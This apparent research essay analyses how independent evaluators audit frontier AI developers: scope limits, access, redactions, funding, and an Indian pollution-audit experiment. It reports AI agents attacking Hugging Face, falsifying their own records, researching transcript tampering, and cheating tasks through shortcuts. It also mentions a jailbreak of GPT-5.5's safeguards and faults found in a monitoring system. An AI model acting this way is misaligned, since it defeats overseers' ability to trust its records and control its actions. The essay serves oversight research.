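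There may have been a legal reason to leave incidents out. In the week of the announcement, according to ITPro, California's attorney general filed a suit against OpenAI that described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a suit will hesitate to let outsiders write about its incident files, and its lawyers would probably advise against it whether or not the files were damning. The company therefore has the most reason to keep incidents out of an audit, even though they are the subject readers would most like an independent account of.

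Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni had just lost his job, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account fits the footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR had proposed something wider.

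The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's terms "extremely narrow", but thought the four projects were reasonable if OpenAI treated them as a first step. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, which they intend to be broader than METR's summer exercise. They had not yet agreed on its scope when OpenAI made its announcement.

### Checking whether OpenAI keeps its promises

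thezvi thinks an evaluator's main job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which none of the four agreements covers. For instance, an auditor checking whether OpenAI followed its rule on safeguards for models at its High threshold would find out who judged the safeguards sufficient, when and on what evidence, and whether anyone objected.

An evaluator who came to doubt OpenAI's management would need access to staff and their messages more than to models. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem to be able to talk to employees at all. Saved versions of a model don't show, for example, whether a manager overruled an objection the night before a release. The access OpenAI granted therefore suits questions about its models, but evaluators would have trouble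 investigating its management.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the company's choice by saying that evaluators get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Starting with the models is reasonable, since they would do the damage. But checking a few release decisions would probably take less computing and fewer specialists than searching through OpenAI's largest training run, so cost doesn't explain why the first phase leaves out such a check. The study that Transluce hopes to do in early 2027 would come closest to one, because OpenAI intends to explain to Transluce how test results inform its release decisions.

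### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic described its programme mostly by what evaluators would be able to see. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, including being able to observe training, speak to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, this access would let Faculty ask about management as well as models, which OpenAI's four agreements mostly don't allow.

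Faculty has other reasons to be careful about what it asks. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and since December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic have had a partnership with a joint business group. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should serve as an embedded evaluator for a developer with which they have other significant business. Anthropic acknowledged that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding were unsettled, and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

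On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It said it couldn't make all the relevant information public because some could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that information and report their evidence and conclusions, so that an outsider would understand Anthropic's systems nearly as well as Anthropic does.

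In the same announcement, Anthropic listed its criteria for evaluators. One is independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets this criterion more easily than Accenture, since METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers. Accenture might also meet it, because a very large consulting firm can have a valuable partnership with Anthropic without depending on it. But the firm could still prefer not to annoy a partner. That conflict would fall outside a rule about dependence but within the open letter's rule about other business.

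METR's earlier access shows how much the new terms could change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October under the older arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

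A reviewer who has only the company's own report can find weak arguments and unsupported conclusions in it, but she is unlikely to learn of an incident the report leaves out. Even if she is completely free to criticise what she reads, she may still be answering questions that the company chose when it wrote the report.

Tests of a single model can be similarly narrow. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research, and said that its summary did not assess the model's alignment. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated Opus 5.5 might assume that it had looked for misalignment, because METR is well known for that. Tom's Guide adds that the agreement was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary but METR approved the final text.

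An evaluator with employee-like access is limited more by its own capacity than by its access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security executive who says METR has six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the reports, training documents and test results, and that "something goes unreviewed". Krell may favour larger audits because of his firm's business, but his objection is a good one. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents.

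Apollo also has six people at OpenAI, but the two teams have very different amounts to examine. METR's team has to decide what to skip. This is better than having the company decide, as long as METR makes the decision itself. If six busy people ask the company's staff where to look, the company's priorities can again influence what they examine, even if the conversation is friendly.

### The case for agreeing the scope first

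Developers have a serious argument for settling what an evaluation will cover before it starts, presented most fully in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). OpenAI recommends that every report state the claim the evaluator set out to test and the evidence that the result is valid. The claim could concern what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards withstand attack, or how several models compare under the same conditions.

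Whether a test finds that a model can break into a network depends partly on the harness and the token limit used. Today's models work through a harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry a failed step. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking exercises when the harness summarised earlier work so that the model could carry on with a long task. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its tests from 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

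Cheating makes the same difficulty worse, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR lowered its estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 from tasks of roughly 13 hours to about 6 hours after it stopped counting successes the model got through shortcuts.

Developers also have a good security reason to give evaluators only what they need to answer their question, because a thief could trick or bribe any outsider who can read the training code. A fixed scope can protect both sides. Without one, a developer that disliked a finding could say the evaluator was never supposed to look there, and an evaluator who found nothing on the main question might search for something embarrassing to publish.

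Outsiders don't always choose good questions. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluation systems grew out of efforts to advertise new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations leave out critical matters, such as how often a model writes code with security holes. Booz Allen has an interest in saying this because it evaluates AI systems for clients, but a test can be weak even when an independent group chose it freely.

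These are good reasons to state the scope clearly, and several are reasons to set it early, but they are weaker reasons to let the developer help set it. METR decided by itself how to measure the length of tasks that models can finish, and could explain the measure to readers without OpenAI's agreement. The playbook does not cover who should choose the claim. In a footnote, OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is the subject of most of the work it arranged in November.

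Readers may never see an evaluator's statement of scope, however well written it is. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators may publish freely about models already on sale, but need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into a system card. An evaluator could follow the playbook exactly and write two careful pages on what she did not test, yet the card might include only a paragraph of her findings.

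The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, said in a 2025 report that outside assessments can confirm, test or supplement a developer's own work. All three begin from what the developer has already done. If a developer has never studied whether its chatbot makes people dependent, an assessor has nothing to confirm or test on that question, and can only supplement the developer's work with its own.

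How much this matters depends on what a developer allows as a supplement. OpenAI also used that word in November 2025, for outside tests done alongside its own under its safety framework. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered scheming and deception, which are not among the three categories the framework tracks. So outside evaluators have sometimes examined questions beyond the framework, at least when the developer was already interested in them.

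The main objection to having evaluators confirm a developer's claims is that the developer chooses which claims they examine. The developer can also narrow a claim through the material it supplies. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a method that got past them on all the malicious requests OpenAI had provided. That discovery was useful, but if the institute had found nothing, the reassurance would have covered only the kinds of request OpenAI provided.

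Apollo's work shows that safety claims can come from someone other than the developer. Apollo recommends in its principles that assessments verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and it then wrote four claims of its own that every developer should have to defend. These claims are too broad for a company to satisfy with one well-prepared example. But Apollo needed OpenAI's consent to test them, and OpenAI decided which models and periods to include.

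Evaluators can also prevent a single developer from choosing the question by putting the same one to several developers. METR did this in its pilot on rogue deployments, which covered four developers from 16 February to 16 March 2026. A company that wanted an easier question would have had to ask for it while its competitors accepted the harder one. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, suggested in September that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would know where to look and would have little reason to be lenient, but Curi reports that some people think such reviews are unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

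An evaluator who dislikes the terms can refuse to give an assessment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A refusal avoids false reassurance but leaves readers without an assessment.

Publishing its proposal before OpenAI announced the agreement may have been a more useful step by METR, because anyone could then compare what METR had wanted with what it got. If METR had made the request privately and later issued a report on one training run, readers would have known what the report covered but not that METR had asked for more.

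## Do evaluators report differently when they need the developer's permission?

METR took a small risk by publishing its proposal, because OpenAI could find the comparison embarrassing and decides whether METR gets access again. An evaluator who needs future access has a reason to be agreeable in the current report, even if the developer isn't paying for it.

### Access without payment

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer took nine days to act on a warning. She can write that managers ignored the warning for nine days, or that they responded after nine days during a busy period. Both sentences might be accurate. If she hopes to examine this developer ten more times, and thinks the harsher sentence adds a 5% chance of never being asked back, then by her estimate using it loses her half an examination on average. She may well choose the milder sentence and correctly believe that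 she hasn't lied.

An evaluator who needs the developer's permission may soften her report for reasons other than greed. If she believes her work prevents disasters, she will value the next ten examinations more than a cynic would, so she may give up more to keep them. She may also worry, even if she is about to retire, that a harsh report will persuade other developers never to let any evaluator in.

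Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for privileged access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Both were describing an incentive to soften findings, which is easier to establish than an actual case of an evaluator doing so.

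METR has been fairly open about its incentives. It is funded mostly by donations and can't accept any from employees of the leading developers. But it uses a lot of free tokens from developers, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR wrote that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". According to an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, whether METR did more work of this kind would depend partly on companies' willingness to work with it and grant the necessary access.

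In the same disclosure, METR says it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR says it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias".

Banning such ties altogether would be hard. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A friend inside a company might help an evaluator by telling her where to look, but the evaluator might also leave out a paragraph that would get the friend into trouble. Readers of the disclosure learn that the ties exist, but not whether or how they affected the evaluation.

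### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices. Unusually, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a history of its drafts, so readers can see where OpenAI could influence the text.

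The agreement contained seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Six closely resembled questions in a proposal METR had published for investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the one about the test. That question is sensible, but it was also the most likely to produce an answer that made the incident look like the result of an odd experiment.

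METR had proposed to investigate whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training, but the agreement excluded these questions. For the training question, METR had wanted to search the training data for similar incidents and ideally to remove parts of the data and observe the effect, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

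OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and gave a reason for each. But it had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, before the period began, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after the period ended.

The evaluators spent six days on site, over three visits, instead of the two days planned. Their evidence was mainly the agents' messages to each other and transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

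| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | The researchers' view of the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Too uncertain about what was missing to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The set held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set covered the vast majority of the agents involved |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers received the full collection of messages late on the last day of the first visit. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data, but said they were happy to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI took that option, and said it would need substantially more time to assemble all the data they had requested.

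During the second visit, the researchers checked how much they were missing. They drew 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and were able to find the agent that had written the message in three cases. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search whose terms they could see. When the researchers repeated the check with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and probably identified the agent behind six more.

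The third visit changed the report a good deal. For example, the researchers learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would have received an honest report without that finding.

The investigators seem to have had some bargaining power. OpenAI wanted a report that people would believe, and an admission that the investigators had seen only a minority of the evidence would have undermined its credibility. OpenAI might have invited them back anyway, and METR credits it for its willingness to share. Still, both return visits followed drafts in which the investigators had written down what they couldn't establish. If they had kept quiet about the gaps to stay on good terms, OpenAI would have had less reason to fill them.

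### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could give a general description of the work's scope and terms, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of method. The authors state on the first page that, apart from the redactions the report mentions, nothing important to the conclusions is missing, so readers have to trust the authors on this but not OpenAI.

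OpenAI commented on more than confidential material. In response, the authors made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction.

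In the same footnote, they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the seven questions "even in light of these tradeoffs". They add that OpenAI was very forthcoming with answers and data, and that bringing outsiders into a live investigation set a strong precedent.

This admission is better evidence than a general worry about incentives, because the authors had nothing to gain from making it and they say that the need for good relations affected actual choices, though they don't say which ones. They still published serious findings, estimating that about 700 agents had joined the attack and reporting that the agents had done extensive research into tampering with their own transcripts. So if the need for good relations had an effect, it was probably on the emphasis. That matters because most people who hear about an 80-page report will read only the summary or a news story based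 on it.

The researchers' praise for OpenAI doesn't help to settle the matter, because investigators would write it if they were grateful and also if they hoped to come back. The free computing credits, worth about $400,000, are not very suspicious either, since the researchers spent them on analysing the data and OpenAI paid no fee.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, based in part on METR's work. METR and Redwood had not seen it beforehand and were not asked to confirm anything in it. A reader of both reports could easily assume that METR and Redwood had checked OpenAI's.

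### A private report and a four-day test

At the same time, METR and Redwood were running the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which lasted from 21 July to 11 August and had tighter rules on publication. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose its redactions. The evaluators found faults, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. According to Reuters, the evaluators told readers to expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

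If the August report has no note about a redaction, readers can rely on the statement on its first page, but they can't infer anything from the absence of such a note in the October summary. This difference matters more because the pilot was not meant to inform the public. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that the evaluators said it was not intended to give full public transparency about the system.

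Evaluators may write more bluntly in a private report to the engineers who can fix a fault than they would in public, where any sentence could end up in a lawsuit. The frank 61-page report may have made the system safer than ten careful pages would have. But outsiders cannot compare the report with the summary, so they cannot tell whether the summary was milder or only shorter.

Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release in September. In a disclosure described by NPR, SecureBio said that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received four business days, or six calendar days. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

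Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, attributed the short notice to companies having "all the bargaining power". Evaluators can refuse, but he thinks their choice depends mostly on how much dignity they have.

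SecureBio disclosed that it had received less time than agreed, even though it will presumably want to test OpenAI's next model. This suggests that evaluators who need a developer's permission don't always keep quiet about things the developer might dislike. It may have helped that SecureBio follows principles based on AEF-1 in every assessment. When an evaluator fills in the same form each time, the developer has less reason to take an awkward entry as an attack, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide each time whether a complaint is worth making.

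The short testing period probably affected SecureBio's findings more than any wish to please OpenAI did. SecureBio had to drop part of the work, and candid reporting could not supply the missing results.

### Who approves the text

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that evaluators could publish freely. Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved.

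The companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot review that METR and Redwood had finished in August was evidently an exception to that practice.

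Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, because a firm that has never handled a developer's secrets might publish one by accident. But it also means that a new evaluator earns the freedom to publish without approval by getting on well with the company whose models it examines. If two new evaluators did equally good work and one wrote a report that Anthropic disliked, the other might gain that freedom first. Anthropic could avoid this by stating in advance when the approval requirement ends, say after two reports without a leak.

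The fear of leaks to rivals is reasonable too. Reuters reports that the two sides discussed having company staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But the second measure would make an evaluator more dependent on the developer she was examining, because she would have no work at another developer to rely on.

Another person told Reuters that secrets and evidence of danger also overlap, which leads to arguments about redactions. A detail of how a company trains its models may be valuable to competitors and also explain why a model misbehaves. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they are awkward here because the developer decides, at least at first, which facts are secret. Apollo's November agreement deals with part of the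 problem by forbidding OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi.

More than 200 researchers signed the open letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions for their work, including protection from retaliation. They evidently thought retaliation was a real possibility, though that doesn't establish that any of them had experienced it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

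Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

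The Wall Street Journal broke the story, citing unnamed people who said the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said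 he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

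Much of this is unproven. OpenAI's statement did not identify the information or the recipient, so outsiders can't judge whether the three broke a rule or how serious any violation was. The researchers are inferring OpenAI's motives when they call the rule a pretext, and Korbak's explanation of his own dismissal differs from the one he says OpenAI gave him. Both sides could also be partly right, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical.

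Employees could become more cautious with evaluators whichever account is true. CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the three and to third parties. Balesni's account is secondhand, and OpenAI disputes the broader account. But an engineer who doesn't know why Korbak lost his job can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe. The evaluator then learns less, and she may leave some of what she learns out of her report because managers could guess who told her.

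Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed its agreement with METR the following month, though for a narrower study than METR had proposed.

### How one could detect an effect on findings

These cases provide good evidence of a motive. An effect on findings is much harder to observe, because observing it would require comparing what an evaluator reported with what she would have reported on the same evidence if she had not needed permission.

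The drafts of the Hugging Face report could provide evidence on this question. METR and Redwood submitted six versions to OpenAI between 1 and 21 August. Someone bound to secrecy could classify each change as a correction, the removal of a secret, a response to new data, or a change of tone. If a conclusion became milder without new evidence to explain it, that would be an effect on findings. If the changes of tone nearly all favoured OpenAI, that would be an effect on emphasis. Finding neither would not rule out an effect, because the authors say that their concern also influenced the drafting, and comparing versions cannot reveal harsh sentences that nobody wrote.

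One could also compare evaluators who need the developer's permission with evaluators who don't, when both test a model that is already on sale. But permission usually comes with access to more evidence. An outsider who tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the raw reasoning that METR could read might have written a less critical report simply because she noticed less cheating. Access can therefore make a report more critical and also give evaluators a reason to phrase the criticism gently, so comparing finished reports wouldn't separate the two effects.

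An experiment could test whether evaluators report differently when they need the developer's permission. A developer could choose some evaluators at random and guarantee them two years of access whatever they wrote, leaving the others on ordinary terms. Both groups would write up the same evidence, and readers who didn't know which group a report came from would score it for severity. The evaluators would have to believe the guarantee, so someone other than the developer would probably have to enforce it.

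Another kind of evidence is how developers treat evaluators that have published criticism. METR's record is mildly reassuring. After the August report, it gained employee-like access at Anthropic in October and the agreement with OpenAI in November. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and dropping it that autumn would have drawn immediate press coverage. A smaller group might stop getting invitations. It could not easily prove why, and it would have no new report in which to mention the loss of access.

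## Does it matter who pays and appoints the auditor?

A small group that depends on a developer's invitations could write more freely if someone else appointed and paid it. The best evidence on whether this changes what auditors report comes from audits of polluting factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

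The court that set up this system had worried about conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

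The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
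4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of factories still under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. These auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

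Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The four changes together reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new terms simply attracted more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs most. The factories had good reason to care about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of those in the sample the year before. An AI developer that gets a bad audit may face little more than bad press, so it might respond less.

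Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat checks would do less good if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would attract customers. And a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take samples if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but that evidence didn't come from the random assignment of factories to the new system.

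This makes it risky to cite the experiment in favour of any single reform. When an AI evaluator refuses a developer's money, that changes who pays the evaluator but not who appoints it, and usually nobody repeats its tests.

The experiment also tested only whether auditors reported honestly. The rules fixed the format of the report and the list of pollutants, which included dust, sulphur dioxide and several measures of water pollution. If each factory could choose what its auditor measured, a factory with too much dust but acceptable sulphur dioxide would ask for a sulphur dioxide reading. A randomly assigned auditor, paid from the central fund and trying to match the engineers' readings, would measure the sulphur dioxide accurately, but the regulator would still not know about the dust.

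### Bias in honest auditors

Psychologists have described a bias that auditors might not notice in themselves, whereas an auditor who reports a reading he never took presumably knows it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, even if they try. Moore and colleagues (2006) called a gradual form of this "moral seduction", in which an auditor makes a small allowance for a client, gets used to it, and makes a slightly larger one the next year.

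Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment on this bias in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 professional auditors five short cases in which the correct accounting was unclear. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the others imagined that they had been hired by a different company that did business with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

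The client in this experiment did not exist, so nobody stood to gain from a lenient answer. Real auditors have to consider lawsuits and their reputations, which may make them stricter, but they also have real clients. If merely imagining a client can shift someone's judgement, refusing a fee may not remove the bias. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer but spends six weeks among its staff could still come to feel that she works for them.

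The Gujarat result is more encouraging, because auditors there became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But a second team could check their work by repeating the measurements. An AI evaluator often has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and a second team can't check that judgment by repeating a measurement. Even repeatable tests may give different results. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a whole system or several agents adds many more sources of variation. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a bonus for matching the other's results would partly reward luck.

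### How AI evaluators get their money

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, which include its reviews of developers' own assessments and its tests of leading models. It also bans donations from developers' employees, a rule that replaced a looser policy. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding.

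METR can afford these rules. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, according to CNBC, which compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a commitment may cover several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million that October, more than all the contributions in its tax filing for that year, so some of that money must have been counted in other years. The new sum is still large for METR, whose *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its three main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026.

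METR now has more trouble finding people than money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes has struggled to hire enough researchers. Developers compete to hire anyone who understands their models. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in a comparable subject. The prospect of such a job could influence an evaluator who would never take a fee from a developer, and a rule about an organisation's funding doesn't address that influence.

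OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay everyone who assesses its models, in money or free use of the models. It adds that some assessors decline and that no payment depends on the results. This last condition rules out the crudest form of pressure, but it covers only the current job, and the auditors in Gujarat also had to consider whether they would be hired again.

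Under one of the contract excerpts OpenAI published with these terms, the agreement's own terms are confidential. An assessor under that contract might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it was paid. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so other agreements may differ.

The for-profit side of the field is growing quickly. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. LMArena (2026) raised $150 million in January at a $1.7 billion valuation. It asks the public to compare models and sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. By December 2025, less than four months after the evaluations went on sale, customers were using more than $30 million worth a year.

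These companies mostly measure how useful models are. LMArena says developers including OpenAI, Google and xAI use its results to improve their products. This gives LMArena a reason to be accurate, because a developer that pays to find its model's weaknesses in legal work gains nothing from a flattering answer. But commercial money goes to the questions customers want answered, and a developer has much less use for a precise figure on how many people depend unhealthily on its chatbot.

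### Who would pick the auditor, and who would pick the question

People have proposed several ways to pay for AI audits that would reduce the developer's influence over the auditor. They have thought less about who should decide what the auditor examines.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Who picks the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled industry fund | Developers, according to how much they invest | The fund | Left open, but the fund approves the methods |
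| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The government sets the outcomes and verifiers work out the standards |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, probably guided by what it might have to pay for |
| Public body | Mostly taxpayers | The government | The government |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator volunteers and the developer agrees | The evaluator and its donors, as far as access allows |

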